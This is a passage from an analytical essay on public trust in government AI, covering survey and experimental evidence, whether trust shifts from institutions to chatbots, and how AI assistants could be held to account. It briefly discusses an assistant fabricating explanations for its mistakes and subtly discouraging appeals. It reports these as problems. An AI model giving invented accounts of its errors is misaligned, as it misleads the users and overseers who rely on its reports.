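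Support for using more AI in government also varied with what people read. Around 45% of those who read about the officials wanted more, compared with 23% of those who read about the efficient system. Wuttke and colleagues think the system in the story had largely satisfied the demand for AI. When the description included a problem, about two-thirds or more wanted less AI.

The paper calls its effects robust across all three areas. All three problems did increase the sense of losing control in each area, but some of the welfare results are weaker. Three of them don't differ reliably from zero: efficient AI without any of the problems raised the sense of losing control by 0.23 points compared with the slow officials, dependency lowered trust by 0.24 points, and poor contestability lowered it by 0.20. On this evidence, people may trust a government that uses a fast AI they can hardly challenge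 about as much as one whose officials take six weeks, though the tenant might not, because her case depends on an appeal.

It is also unclear how much of this is about AI. No version described human officials who worked quickly, and one of the two questions about trust asked whether the government makes "quick and good decisions", so speed alone could explain the gain. The versions also didn't include human officials whom nobody could challenge or understand, so participants may have been objecting to unaccountable offices in general. The researchers note that the scenarios were hypothetical and the participants were not a random sample of the population.

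### Failure-by-success

Wuttke and colleagues explain their results with principal-agent theory, which studies what happens when one party (the principal) gives a task to another (the agent) that it cannot fully supervise. When a government gives work to AI, the public is the ultimate principal. An AI agent has no selfish motives, but its results can still differ from what the public wanted, and the people responsible may not be able to see why.

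The term "failure-by-success" describes how an AI's early success could later undermine trust. The AI makes a service faster and people approve, so the government uses it more widely. The government then loses the staff who know how to do the work, until officials can no longer check the AI properly or take the task back. People gradually notice, and the early gain in trust becomes a loss.

British government helplines take more than 100,000 calls a day, and the government hopes that GOV.UK Chat will reduce the number. Suppose the chatbot handles 50,000 of these calls and the government halves the helpline staff. If one in ten of the chatbot's answers fails and those people phone instead, the helplines would receive 55,000 calls a day with staff for only 50,000, and waiting times would grow. The staffing figures are invented, but the problem would arise wherever a government cuts staff according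 to how many people use a chatbot rather than how many it helps.

The experiment supports only the last part of this account, that people dislike these problems once they know about them. Its participants read different descriptions on a single occasion. They did not see a good service become impossible to challenge over several years, so the study cannot show that success leads to dependency or that the public would notice if it did. The account also fits some deployments better than others. MyCity's chatbot failed too early for New York to become dependent on it. GOV.UK Chat is more likely to create dependency because it mostly works.

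### Whether a chatbot can listen

Gordon (2026) argues in *Governments Can Use AI to Repair Public Trust* that a government could avoid all of these failures and still misunderstand why people distrust it. He had spent nearly two decades designing ways for local governments to involve the public, and was writing just after the Trump administration launched America.gov, a federal website with a chatbot. In his view, people trust messengers rather than information, and messengers earn this trust by listening before they speak. Hopes for tools like America.gov rest instead on the idea that people will trust the government more if it gives them better information.

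His main complaint is that cities hold meetings, run surveys and collect comments but, in his experience, are seldom inclined to act on the results, partly because they fear having to answer for them. A chatbot gives such a city another way to talk to people.

Gordon contrasts this with Evanston, Illinois. In 2022 the city received health data showing that life expectancy in a mostly Black neighbourhood was 16 years below the city's average. Before publishing the figures, the city invited the neighbourhood's residents to examine them, add what they knew and discuss the consequences. Gordon reports that residents were generally willing to work with the city on the problem, rather than suspicious of its numbers or motives.

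A single city with no comparison is weak evidence, but the British phone mast experiment supports the same conclusion. Participants gave the council little credit for consulting residents when it then overrode them.

Gordon does not want governments to abandon chatbots, and thinks rejecting new technology would be misguided. Governments can also learn from the questions people ask a chatbot. The Government Digital Service already studies its chatbot's conversation logs to find failures, and knows that people ask most about tax, driving and benefits. If hundreds of tenants asked a council's chatbot about money they were holding for relatives, the council could add a line about it to its letters. If they asked a private assistant instead, the council would not learn that its letters had confused them. This may be the best reason for a public body to have its own chatbot, provided somebody reads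 the logs and has the authority to change the letters.

### Where the credit and blame go

A good chatbot may raise regard for the agency behind it. In the welfare part of the UK experiment, reading about a fast, consistent AI system raised trust in the government by 0.67 points, the largest gain of the three areas. Research on charities and aid suggests that people credit whoever they can see, and users of GOV.UK Chat see the government's name rather than Anthropic's. In rural Pakistan, news that the state courts had become faster drew people back to them from informal rivals. A quick public chatbot might similarly win back some of the people who now take their letters to a private assistant.

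This argument depends on the chatbot working, and it is still an inference. The UK participants read about a service but didn't use it. The GOV.UK Chat survey measured whether people found the tool useful and were satisfied with it. This is at most what Easton calls specific support, because someone can like the chatbot without thinking better of the tax office.

Opinion polls will not easily settle the matter. In October 2026, YouGov's *How much, if at all, would you trust an AI chatbot* (2026) asked Americans about a chatbot run by the federal government to answer questions about its services. Respondents who would not trust it might distrust AI, the federal government or both. Those who would might mean only that it could probably give the right deadline for a passport form, which requires much less trust than accepting its decisions.

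So far, credit and blame seem to go mainly to governments and the politicians who run them, and there is no clear sign that the AI gains legitimacy. Mamdani blamed Adams for the chatbot, and in the UK experiment, trust in the government rose or fell depending on the system it used. Diella received a minister's title, but there is no good evidence that Albanians regard it as a rightful authority. Even for governments, the evidence concerns trust and political blame, and nobody in these cases had to decide whether to obey.

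A proper test would have to involve bad news. Researchers could give people the same refusal from an official, a government chatbot and a private assistant, then ask whether they accept it and what they now think of the agency. The tenant would be a good participant, since half of her money is her mother's and she has strong reason to hope that the refusal is wrong.

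## Do people move their trust from institutions to AI?

Most claims that AI is drawing trust away from institutions rest on opinion polls, and many trace back to a single figure, 58%, from a series of online surveys about AI called Global Dialogues. The Collective Intelligence Project runs the surveys and questions about 1,000 people from around 70 countries in each round.

### What the 58% measured

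The 58% figure has been reported with two meanings. According to *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*, 58% of participants in the fourth round trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, while 28% trusted elected officials to do so. *How the World Lives with AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project's summary of the 2025 rounds, and its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* instead say that 58% trust chatbots more than they trust their elected representatives. Someone who trusts both equally would count only under the first meaning, while someone who distrusts both, but distrusts the chatbot a little less, would count only under the second.

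The first meaning is almost certainly correct. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* explains that the surveys asked how far people trusted chatbots to act in their best interests. It compares chatbots with faith and community leaders by subtracting the level of trust in one from the level of trust in the other. Only one of the questions it describes directly compares AI with representatives, on who would make better decisions, and about 37% of participants chose AI.

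Out of 100 participants, 58 trust their chatbot and 28 trust elected officials. Between 30% and 58% therefore trust their chatbot but not elected officials. The share is 30% if everyone who trusts elected officials also trusts their chatbot, and 58% if nobody trusts both.

The fourth round, in May 2025, had 1,058 participants. The full-year summary puts trust in chatbots at 55%, probably because it also draws on other rounds.

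### Deciding better and having the right to decide

The same surveys asked whether AI could make better decisions on people's behalf than their government representatives. In the fourth round, 38% agreed. The summary of 2025 gives 37%, and the Collective Intelligence Project cites 36.6% in a 2026 article on Round 9, but neither source identifies the round its figure comes from. The 36.6% is probably the 2025 result before rounding, so it is little evidence of opinion in 2026.

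Agreement rose slightly in each of three rounds between March and August 2025. *A global snapshot of trust and AI* describes the belief as one that "the global public consistently reported", although more than 60% of participants did not share it.

In Round 9, 1,103 participants in 69 countries answered a more useful question about how they would most like their community to make decisions. 3.7% wanted an AI to decide on their behalf, while 49.7% wanted an AI to help them understand the issues so that they could decide for themselves. If the 36.6% figure is a fair guide, people who think AI could make better decisions than their representatives outnumber those who want it to decide by about ten to one. The comparison is rough, because people tend to agree with a statement more readily than they pick the same idea from a list of options. But the gap makes sense if people judge how well an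 AI would decide separately from whether it should have the authority to decide.

Another question in Round 9 tested this separation more directly by asking participants to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans. Even so, 70.6% said AI should never set a criminal sentence, and 65.8% said it should never decide the rules that everyone lives under. This is some of the best survey evidence against the third step of the transfer argument, because the question ruled out lower accuracy as a reason to object.

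However, Round 9 respondents showed little confidence in representatives. Only 8.4% wanted a human to decide on their behalf, as an elected councillor does. Nearly half (48.7%) said that one of the main barriers to having a say was that their view would change nothing. Respondents seem to want to make the decisions themselves, contrary to the stealth democracy argument, although saying so in a survey takes less effort than attending a planning meeting.

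People were more open to AI in routine cases. A third (33.0%) would rather get a quick answer from an AI that applied existing rules than have a longer meeting in person. The tenant's claim is closer to these routine cases than to a criminal sentence. Participants also chose AI over human help in every area the survey covered, by 46.7% to 35.8% for decisions about local services and by 47.8% to 28.0% for local taxes and spending. Any shift towards AI here would be away from the charity adviser rather than the council.

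### Who answered, and what they thought the question meant

The *2025 Global Dialogues Index* calls its participants "a representative sample of the globe", but the article on Round 9 warns that the survey is not a nationally representative poll. The organisers recruited participants through Prolific, a website that finds people for online studies, and 67% of them were under 35. They were also more urban and more comfortable online than the general population, and everyone needed a reliable internet connection.

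Polls with broader samples find much less trust. Ipsos' *Global Trustworthiness Index 2026* (2026) surveyed people in 31 countries about the trustworthiness of various professions and, for the first time, AI chatbots. On average, 23% considered chatbots trustworthy and 40% considered them untrustworthy. Ipsos' *Médecins, politiques, IA* (2026) reports even less trust in France.

| Survey | Trust chatbots | Trust politicians |
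|---|---|---|
| Global Dialogues, May 2025 | 58% | 28% |
| Ipsos, 31 countries, 2026 | 23% | 13% |
| Ipsos, France, 2026 | 15% | 8% |

In all three surveys, about twice as many people trust chatbots as trust politicians, which supports that part of the popular claim. But only Global Dialogues found that most people trust chatbots, and Ipsos interprets the French figure of 15% as a sign of rejection.

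Age explains part of the difference. Ifop, a French polling company, surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 adults in July 2026 for *Présidentielle 2027* (2026) and found that 19% trusted what AI told them about politics. The share was 34% among those under 35 and 5% among those aged 65 or over. About a quarter of French adults are under 35, so trust among everyone older must average about 14%. If 67% of the sample had been under 35, as in Round 9, the overall figure would have been about 0.67 × 34 + 0.33 × 14, or 27%. A sample that young therefore adds perhaps eight points, which leaves most of the gap between 19% and 58% unexplained.

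The difference in wording probably matters more. Global Dialogues asked about acting in people's best interests, and many participants were probably thinking of an assistant they had chosen and used. Ipsos asked about chatbots in general, on a list that included doctors, bankers and advertising executives. The tenant could easily trust the assistant that drafted her appeal and still say that chatbots in general are untrustworthy.

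The two surveys give opposite results on whether people trust AI more than its makers. In the Global Dialogues summary, 55% trusted chatbots and about 34% trusted AI companies. In the Ipsos survey, 23% found chatbots trustworthy and 31% found tech entrepreneurs trustworthy. Americans rated entrepreneurs lower, with 22% finding them trustworthy and 38% untrustworthy. *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (Lahiri, 2026) reports a poll by CNBC and Generation Lab in which 1,088 people rated nine industry leaders. A majority distrusted each one, from 65% for Microsoft's Satya Nadella to 81% for Palantir's Alex Karp.

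The results also depend on whom people compared with AI, and politicians are easy to outrank in trust. In Global Dialogues, chatbots also ranked above civil servants, but below public research institutions, some of which are state-run. None of these figures measures trust in courts or tribunals, or diffuse support for parliament as distinct from support for its current members.

### From a ranking to a story about movement

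Reports soon described the gap in trust between chatbots and politicians as a movement of trust from politicians to chatbots. Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025) said trust was "flowing away from institutions and toward digital companions" and cited the 58% and 28% figures, neither of which measures change over time. *A global snapshot of trust and AI* likewise describes trust as "shifting to corporate interfaces".

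The French press did much the same with the Ipsos survey. *Un sondage l'affirme* (Chauvin, 2026) reports that AI assistants now surpass elected politicians and, following another outlet, describes the curves as crossing. But Ipsos had never asked about chatbots before, so it had no earlier figure for them from which to draw a curve. The article itself notes that politicians were already near the bottom of the ranking between 2021 and 2024.

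To see why a gap cannot show movement, imagine two countries where 50% of people trust AI and 28% trust parliament in 2026.

| | Trust in AI, 2024 | Trust in AI, 2026 | Trust in parliament, 2024 | Trust in parliament, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First country | 30% | 50% | 28% | 28% |
| Second country | 30% | 50% | 48% | 28% |

A poll taken only in 2026 would find the same 22-point gap in both countries. In the first country, trust in AI rose and trust in parliament did not fall.

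In the second country, trust in AI rose by 20 points and trust in parliament fell by 20, but this could happen without any transfer. Suppose there was an expenses scandal in 2025, and that of 100 people, 50 started using an AI assistant and 50 did not. In each group, 24 people trusted parliament before the scandal and 14 did afterwards. The total falls from 48 to 28, as in the table, but people who never used an assistant lost as much trust as those who did, so AI had nothing to do with the fall.

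The first country's flat line could also be misleading. Perhaps ten people lost faith in parliament after an AI assistant criticised it, and ten others gained some after an assistant helped them get a reply from their representative. Neither effect would show in the average, so researchers have to follow the same individuals and compare them with similar people who do not use AI.

### What the trends look like

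Attitudes towards AI in the United States have mostly become more negative, which is not what we would expect if trust were moving to AI on a large scale. Lahiri reports that 52% of Americans told the Pew Research Center they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Among adults under 30, the figure was 55%. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' views of AI had worsened after two years of improvement, most of all among young adults. People can worry about AI's effect on society and still rely on their own assistant, so these surveys are stronger evidence against broad enthusiasm for AI than against private attachment to it.

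Trust in the American government is low, but it started falling long before chatbots. The Washington Examiner's *Public trust in the government at one of its lowest points* (2026) cites Pew data in which trust has trended downwards since the 1960s, with 17% of Americans trusting the federal government in 2025.

A shorter series, from the non-profit Partnership for Public Service, covers the years in which chatbots spread, and its swings follow politics much more closely than they follow the use of AI. *Building Trust in Government Pt. 2* (Mullan) reports that trust fell from 35% in 2022 to 28% in 2024, a period that includes the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. A year later, *Only 1 in 3 Americans trust the government, survey finds* (Silva, 2025) reported that about a third of Americans had confidence in federal institutions, with a dramatic rise among Republicans, whose party had just won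 back the presidency. The Partnership's *Americans continue to disapprove of the management and operations of the federal government* then found that the share of Republicans who thought the government's management was heading in the right direction had fallen from 69% to 51% in a year.

Americans can also distrust both institutions and AI. Fortune (2026) reports a September poll in which majorities had little or no trust in what the federal government told them about elections, foreign affairs or the environment. In the same poll, AP-NORC (2026) found continuing scepticism about AI, even though more people were using it as a source.

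Other democracies do not show the slump in trust that a large transfer would produce. The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, surveyed 33 member countries, mostly between September and November 2025, according to its *Drivers of Trust Over Time*. The OECD's *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026) reports that trust in government held up. Hundreds of millions of people took up AI assistants over the same period. In the survey's 2024 wave, 69% of people who felt they had a say in what the government did had high or moderately high trust in it, against 22% of those who felt they had none. Many people evidently feel unheard by their governments, so an assistant that responds to them could win their trust. But the steady average suggests that assistants have not yet much changed what these people think of the government.

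### Using AI for politics without deferring to it

*IA et politique* (Craplet, Lapointe and Zulfikarpasic, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 1,000 adults in France. A quarter of respondents, and 54% of those aged 18 to 24, had asked an AI model about a politician or party. In an Ifop survey seven months later, a smaller share, 19%, said they trusted AI's political information. The samples were different, but some people probably ask AI about politics without believing the answers.

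Ifop then asked what people would do if an AI recommended the presidential candidate who best matched their opinions. Most (68%) said they would ignore the recommendation completely, 29% would consider it alongside other information, and 3% would probably follow it. People were more interested in help understanding politics. For example, 43% would use AI to find out how a reform would affect them personally.

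Among people aged 18 to 24, 11% would probably follow the recommendation and another 42% would consider it. This could be an early sign of deference in the generation that uses AI most. But the sample of 1,000 adults probably included only about a hundred people of that age, so the 11% may represent about eleven people. Some young users are also critical of AI. Election Analysis' *From chatbots to the ballotbox*, on the 2026 Scottish Parliament election, reports that belief in AI bias was highest among people aged 16 to 24, at 48%, and nearly as high among those aged 25 to 34.

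All of these answers are predictions, and people are poor judges of what influences them. A voter who says she would ignore an assistant's recommendation may still absorb one from the way it summarises two manifestos. That influence would not mean she regarded the assistant as an authority, since she would think she had made up her own mind.

### Whether distrust of government makes people want AI

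Surveys in both Britain and Japan found that people who trusted the government were more accepting of AI in parliament. The transfer argument implies the opposite, that people who have given up on government should be the keenest on AI. For the surveys, part of a project called TrustTracker, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025), in *Democracy by algorithm?*, asked 990 people in the UK and 2,117 in Japan about AI that helps members of parliament make better decisions and about AI or robots that decide instead of them. People in both countries preferred the first, and British respondents were especially opposed to the second.

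The same researchers also found this pattern outside parliament. In *Support for AI in Public Administration* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2026), trust in government was consistently associated with support for AI in administrative work. Both publics were fairly comfortable with AI doing routine tasks but less comfortable with it making complex or discretionary decisions. The Oxford Internet Institute's *New report calls for decisive government action to help build public trust* describes a survey of 3,727 British adults in which enthusiasm for AI was strongly related to trust in public institutions to regulate it. Across countries, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that people in Southeast Asia are the most optimistic about AI and also trust their governments most to regulate it.

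On this evidence, trust in AI and trust in government tend to go together. This counts against the transfer argument, but there are two reasons not to treat it as a refutation. The first is that most of these questions were about AI that the government would use or regulate. Someone who distrusts the government has good reason to distrust its AI too, but might feel differently about an assistant that helps her fight the council.

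The other reason is that some people are more trusting than others, and tend to rate governments, AI and their neighbours all highly. Suppose that using an assistant lowers everyone's trust in government by half a point. Trusting people would still rate both government and AI higher than suspicious people do, so a survey would find that people who trust AI more also trust government more, even though using AI had reduced their trust in government.

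In König's German survey, as Pickering and colleagues summarise it, people who wanted a liberal or participatory democracy were more sceptical of AI in political decisions, while people who judged democracy by its results were more favourable. People with populist views were also sceptical, perhaps because they see AI as part of the political elite they distrust rather than an alternative to it.

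### Experiments with AI as the decision-maker

Unlike surveys about AI in general, experiments can present people with the same decision made by different decision-makers. In an early example, *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union* (2020), Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich described decisions to 572 participants as made by politicians alone, by an AI system alone, or by politicians and AI together. Participants thought the existing arrangement, with politicians alone, gave citizens the most say. They saw no difference between politicians alone and politicians with AI in the quality of the process or its results. They tended to regard decisions by AI alone as illegitimate.

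That was before ChatGPT, when few participants would have had a conversation with an AI system. Later research has found more trust in AI's competence but has not overturned the main finding. Pickering and colleagues cite work by Haesevoets and others (2024) in which people trusted AI nearly as much as human experts to produce good results. The British public still strongly preferred to have AI make a recommendation and a human official decide. In Japan, Aoki (2021) found that assuring people that humans remained involved significantly increased their trust in the outcome.

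Safeguards also affect public support for AI. In a British experiment by Horvath and colleagues (2023), participants compared imaginary public services that differed in several ways at once. They were more supportive of AI when it was accurate and transparent and offered an accessible way to appeal, and less supportive when private companies were involved. A privately run assistant would therefore start at a disadvantage if it ever claimed to decide anything. In the UK experiment on tax, welfare and bail by Wuttke and colleagues (2025), trust gained through efficiency disappeared when people could not challenge the system.

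These experiments share a limit with the older research on listening, because in nearly all of them AI works for a government that already has the right to decide. The transfer argument holds only if people grant authority to an AI system outside the state after using it for months. Reading a paragraph about an unfamiliar system cannot reproduce the experience of consulting the same assistant every day during a parent's illness.

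### A test that could detect transfer

To test whether people move their trust from institutions to AI, researchers can encourage a random half of participants to use an assistant. Comparing existing users with non-users would be unreliable, because users are younger, more often male and better off, and researchers cannot easily forbid people to use AI for two years.

Suppose researchers recruit 4,000 adults who rarely use AI assistants. Half get a free subscription to one and a weekly suggestion for using it, such as asking it to explain an official letter. The other half get a weekly link to an ordinary advice website, so that both groups receive the same amount of attention. Everyone answers the same questions at the start and every six months for two years.

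At the end, 60% of the encouraged group and 20% of the other group use an assistant every week, so encouragement changed the habits of 40 people in every 100. Average trust in courts and councils, on a scale from 0 to 10, is 4.8 in the encouraged group and 5.0 in the other. People who would have used AI anyway and people who never would are equally common in both groups, so the 0.2-point difference must come from the 40% whose habits changed. Their trust fell by about half a point on average (0.2 ÷ 0.4). This assumes that encouragement affected trust only through AI use.

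The study has to be large because the effect is diluted. If people's scores typically lie about 2.4 points from the average, chance would produce a difference of around 0.08 between two groups of 2,000, so an effect of 0.2 would stand out. With 200 in each group, chance would produce a difference of about 0.24, and researchers couldn't tell whether AI had any effect.

To show that trust had moved to AI and not just fallen, the researchers would also have to ask whether people would accept an unwelcome ruling from an assistant, and whether they would accept one from a court. If people became more willing to accept the assistant's ruling and less willing to accept the court's, that would fit the transfer argument. If they only became less willing to accept the court's, assistants would be damaging institutions without replacing them, while a rise only in willingness to accept the assistant's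 would mean people had added an authority without giving one up.

Participants can answer questions about rulings without having to act on their answers, so the study should also record behaviour. With permission, researchers could check whether participants voted, paid their council bills on time and took disputes to a tribunal. A rise in appeals alone would be hard to interpret, since it might mean that people trusted the tribunal more or that an AI assistant had made the form easier to fill in.

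An experiment that took weeks rather than years could use a method from rural Pakistan, where villagers who heard that state courts had become faster thought less well of informal councils. Researchers could tell a random half of their participants, truthfully, how well assistants now answer questions about benefit law, and then ask all participants what they think of the tribunal. This would test only the effect of good news about AI, but if that news alone lowered people's regard for tribunals, the fourth step of the transfer argument would look much stronger.

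Nobody seems to have run either study, though some research comes close. The AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* describes British research on how using AI to look up politics and current affairs affects people's knowledge of key issues, which is a different outcome from their trust in institutions. *AI-Generated Political Information and Democracy* (Biddle, Chernykh and Sanhueza Petrarca, 2025) plans an experiment with about 3,500 Australian adults that measures trust in the authorities, confidence in elections and support for democracy. Its participants read short descriptions of AI use rather than using AI themselves, so it can test how news about AI affects trust, but not how using an assistant affects it.

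The 28-day ChatGPT study by Shi and colleagues had the most suitable design, because it followed the same people through daily use. But it had no group without AI, and its questions were about whom people would confide in. Also asking participants, at the start and the end, about accepting a court's decision would at least have shown whether people who confide in an assistant come to see courts differently from people who only ask it for facts.

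## What it would take to hold an AI assistant to account

Suppose the tenant's assistant wrongly told her that the money she holds for her mother counts as her own savings, so she dropped her appeal and went without £80 a week. It also gave 5,000 other tenants the same wrong answer. She now wants somebody to explain what happened, argue it out with her and put it right for her and the others.

She could go to the assistant, to the company that makes it or, if the council checks claims with the same AI model, to the council. Accountability requires information, debate and consequences, and the assistant, the company and the council would each offer her a different mix of these.

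### Who has to answer

*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) describes accountability as a chain of steps that begins when someone gives an AI system a task. A forum then asks for an explanation, receives a response, discusses it, reaches a judgment and imposes a sanction, after which the developers change the system. Kun lists the change separately because he thinks the whole process is meant to improve future conduct. His model is Magna Carta, which in 1215 gave 25 barons the job of watching the king of England. Any four of them could bring him a complaint and demand redress, and if he refused, the barons could use force.

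The assistant will give the tenant an explanation within seconds, but the company has better information. It has the instructions it gave the model, the results of its tests and perhaps the 5,000 conversations. It has no general duty to show her any of this except her own data. The council has to give her reasons, but it may not have them if it bought the system from someone else.

Houston's school district used a private company's algorithm to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test scores. The district relied on these estimates when it dismissed teachers and awarded pay rises, but neither the district nor the teachers could find out how the software calculated them. The teachers won in court about a decade after the district introduced the algorithm, and the district stopped using it. A public body can therefore answer to courts and voters and still be unable to explain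 its own decisions.

According to Kun, discussions of accountable AI often leave out debate. Debate was missing even from his example of accountability done well. In 2020, outside researchers examined the code of pymetrics, a company whose software screened job applicants. They checked whether it correctly applied an American guideline under which no group's selection rate should fall below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. For instance, if 50% of men are selected, at least 40% of women should be. The company passed, and would have had 30 days to fix any problem before the researchers published it. But the researchers reached their judgment without discussing it with the company, and publication was the only sanction. Rejected applicants had no role, and the company's chief executive co-wrote the paper reporting the result.

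The assistant differs most clearly from the other two in the consequences it can face. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* points out that penalties work on officials because people value their time, income and rank, which a court or an employer can take away. The company can retrain or withdraw a faulty assistant, but any loss falls on the company. Companies do sometimes pay for what their systems do, as when the UK's data protection regulator fined TikTok £12.7 million in 2023 for misusing children's data.

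### Why the assistant's own explanation is not enough

If the tenant asks the assistant why it got the rule wrong, it will probably apologise and say that it applied the general rule and overlooked an exception. That may be true, but if she had wrongly accused it of a mistake, it might well have apologised just as fluently and made up a reason. Revel and Pénigaud (2025) argue in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that language models are unreliable at answering for themselves for the same reason that they are good at justifying whatever someone asks them to justify.

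Christian List and Philip Pettit say that we can treat a group such as a church or a company as an agent if it keeps to a coherent position, so that others know what to expect of it. If a council officer writes to a tenant that money held for a relative does not count, the next tenant can quote the letter. But when an assistant admits a mistake to one user, that does not correct its answers in 5,000 other conversations, and it may make the same mistake tomorrow.

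People also give self-serving accounts of what they have done, as Revel and Pénigaud acknowledge. They reply that officials are liable for their choices and are supposed to care about the principles they apply. Liability seems to matter more, because an official who cares nothing for the rules is still accountable if a tribunal can overturn her decisions and the council can sack her.

The assistant's explanation can still be useful evidence. It may point an investigator to the passage of guidance that the model misread, and the investigator can then change that passage, repeat the question and see whether the answer changes. This requires records, which the company or the council has to decide in advance to keep. *A Moral Agency Framework* warns that digital systems do not automatically produce the records that accountability needs or protect them from alteration.

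### Customers, courts, reporters and regulators

A company might object that it already answers to plenty of people. Its customers can leave far more easily than citizens can. The tenant could switch to another assistant in a few minutes, but she would have to move house to get another council. People who have lost money can sue, reporters can embarrass the company and regulators can fine it.

In *Superagency* (2025), which Kun criticises, Reid Hoffman and Greg Beato rely heavily on customers to hold AI developers to account. They want developers to be free to release AI without asking permission and then improve it based on user feedback. Nick Grossman had earlier made a similar argument using the example of ride-hailing drivers, who lose work if passengers rate them badly. Kun compares this to a king telling his barons that they don't need Magna Carta because anyone who thinks he plunders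 too much can leave England.

The comparison with barons is a little unfair, since a baron who left England lost his land, while a user who leaves an assistant loses a subscription and some saved conversations. But leaving protects only the person who leaves. To be accountable the way a council is, the company would have to answer to somebody who can demand a change in how the assistant treats everyone.

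Customers can do this only when many of them notice the same fault. Suppose the assistant has 10 million users, and one in ten of the 5,000 tenants discovers the mistake and leaves. The company loses 500 customers, or 0.005% of the total, and has no reason to connect their departure with housing benefit. The market works better in Kun's example of network equipment, where makers submit their products to independent testing because customers won't buy a Wi-Fi hotspot that fails to connect to some of their devices. A wrong answer about savings looks just like a right one, so most of the tenants will never know they have something to complain about.

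Courts mostly decide claims one at a time. The airline whose chatbot misled a customer faced one claim, although fear of more may have made it and others more careful. The tenant would have a harder case, because she would have to show that the assistant's maker owed her a duty and that the assistant's answer caused her loss. The company would probably point to a warning that users should check important information.

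Reporters can put the same question to the assistant a hundred times, find what a single user cannot, and publish the results. But they cannot compel the company to hand over its records or change anything.

Regulators come closest to passing the test. A regulator with the right powers can demand documents, hear the company's defence and order a change that covers every user, and it answers to an elected parliament. But it can only enforce the law. An assistant might give accurate information but be slightly too ready to tell people that an appeal isn't worth the trouble. This habit could cost tenants more in total than the mistake about savings, but it probably breaks no law, so only the company could decide to change it.

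Kun concludes that neither markets nor legal requirements are yet strong enough to make AI products reliably accountable. The objection does show that companies making AI assistants are more accountable than the comparison with a king suggests, especially for large, visible or unlawful harms. But the objection is much weaker for small, lawful harms that affect a great many people.

Companies can also create their own forums. Meta, for example, set up an Oversight Board that works rather like a court and publishes reasoned opinions on the company's decisions about what people may post. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* accepts that such bodies can make a company's decisions less arbitrary. But it argues that they cannot justify the company having so much power over public speech, and it has the same doubt about the "constitutions" that AI companies write for their models. A board for AI assistants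 might still be worth having if it could order a correction for all 5,000 tenants and the company had to comply.

### Good answers and shared control

Even if the mistake had never happened and the assistant were nearly always right, some philosophers would say that something was still missing. In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, Pettit (2019) considers three things that might justify a state's power over its citizens: the benefits it provides, the expertise and virtue of the people who run it, and the fact that it does not impose an independent will on them. He prefers the third, which he takes from a tradition that goes back to the Roman Republic. On this view, people who are in someone else's power are not free, however kindly they are treated. Citizens avoid this by sharing equally in control of what the state does.

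Pettit (2013), in *Democratic control*, argues that to control government, people need an influence on it that is individualised (each person has a share), unconditioned (the share does not depend on anyone's goodwill) and efficacious (it makes a difference). That influence must also push government in a direction they find acceptable. The tenant does influence her assistant, which does most of what she asks. But her influence lasts only as long as the company allows it, and it doesn't extend beyond her own conversation.

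Revel and Pénigaud apply Pettit's idea to a more ambitious proposal, in which AI would work out what the public wants and the government would do it. Nobody could check that a language model had given millions of written opinions equal weight, whereas everyone can see that a vote, though crude, counts each person once.

There may also be no single thing that the public wants. To adapt an example of theirs, suppose seven residents rank three savings limits from most to least preferred. Four rank them low, middle, high; two rank them middle, high, low; and one ranks them high, middle, low. The low limit wins on first choices, with four of seven. If a first choice earns two points and a second choice one, the middle limit wins by nine points to eight. An AI system that announced the residents' will would need a rule for combining their rankings, and whoever chose that rule would decide the limit.

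It is less clear that Pettit's argument covers a private assistant, because he is concerned with power that people cannot escape. He even says that, in a sense, a state has no monopoly power over foreign residents, since they are formally free to leave. The tenant is freer than they are, because she can ignore the assistant or replace it. His argument would apply more strongly if the council let the model decide her claim, or if every assistant she could switch to ran on the same few models and behaved in the same ways.

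The best reply to Pettit is that results matter most. The tenant needs money for her rent. Her vote, one among many thousands, gives her almost no influence over the council, while better-organised residents have more than their share. People want control over their rulers largely because uncontrolled rulers tend to behave badly. If an AI system could be relied on to behave well, keeping slower and less accurate officials for the sake of shared control would subject poor tenants to delays and mistakes because of other people's principles.

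Suppose officials decide 85 of every 100 tenants' claims correctly and appeals correct 10 of the 15 mistakes, so that 95 tenants end up with the right result. An AI system that decides 95 claims correctly, with no appeals, achieves the same result sooner. If tenants can also appeal against the AI's decisions, and appeals correct three of its five mistakes, the total rises to 98. Someone who cares only about results should therefore want appeals as well, provided the improvement justifies the expense. But if the AI becomes so accurate that appeals hardly ever succeed, that person would close the tribunal, while Pettit would keep it.

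Revel and Pénigaud argue that citizens authorise their governments on conditions, and can withdraw their support when the conditions fail. If citizens came to regard an AI system as wiser than any human, nobody would seem qualified to object to it, and their support would become unconditional. They would then have no way to find out if its results got worse. Without a tribunal, the council could still have an independent expert recheck a sample of claims, because there is usually a right answer under benefit law. An expert couldn't check the savings limit this way, because people disagree about what a good limit would achieve.

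### Whom the public wants to answer

When a council uses AI, many people have a hand in each decision, including programmers, managers and the officer who signs the letter, and many others may want an account of it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When artificial intelligence meets accountability*, call this the "problem of many hands and eyes" and tested how ordinary people would resolve it. They gave participants short descriptions of accountability arrangements for AI in the public sector. The nine possible arrangements varied who gave the account (the AI system, its developers or the officials who operated it) and who received it (citizens, political leaders or experts).

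Participants thought it more legitimate for humans to give the account than for AI systems to do so, and they preferred officials to developers in this role. They also thought it more legitimate for citizens to receive the account than for political leaders or experts to receive it. This fits the Global Dialogues surveys, in which far more people wanted AI to help them decide than to decide for them.

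Both preferences are hard to satisfy. The officer who signs the letter usually knows less about the model than its developers do, and in Houston nobody in the school district could have explained the teachers' scores. If officials are to answer to the public, their contracts need to require AI companies to give them this information. Acting as a forum is also harder for citizens than for a parliamentary committee, because the 5,000 tenants do not know one another or even know that they share a problem. Wang and colleagues measured which arrangements people consider legitimate, but an arrangement can look legitimate without getting any mistakes corrected.

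### Named officials and appeals

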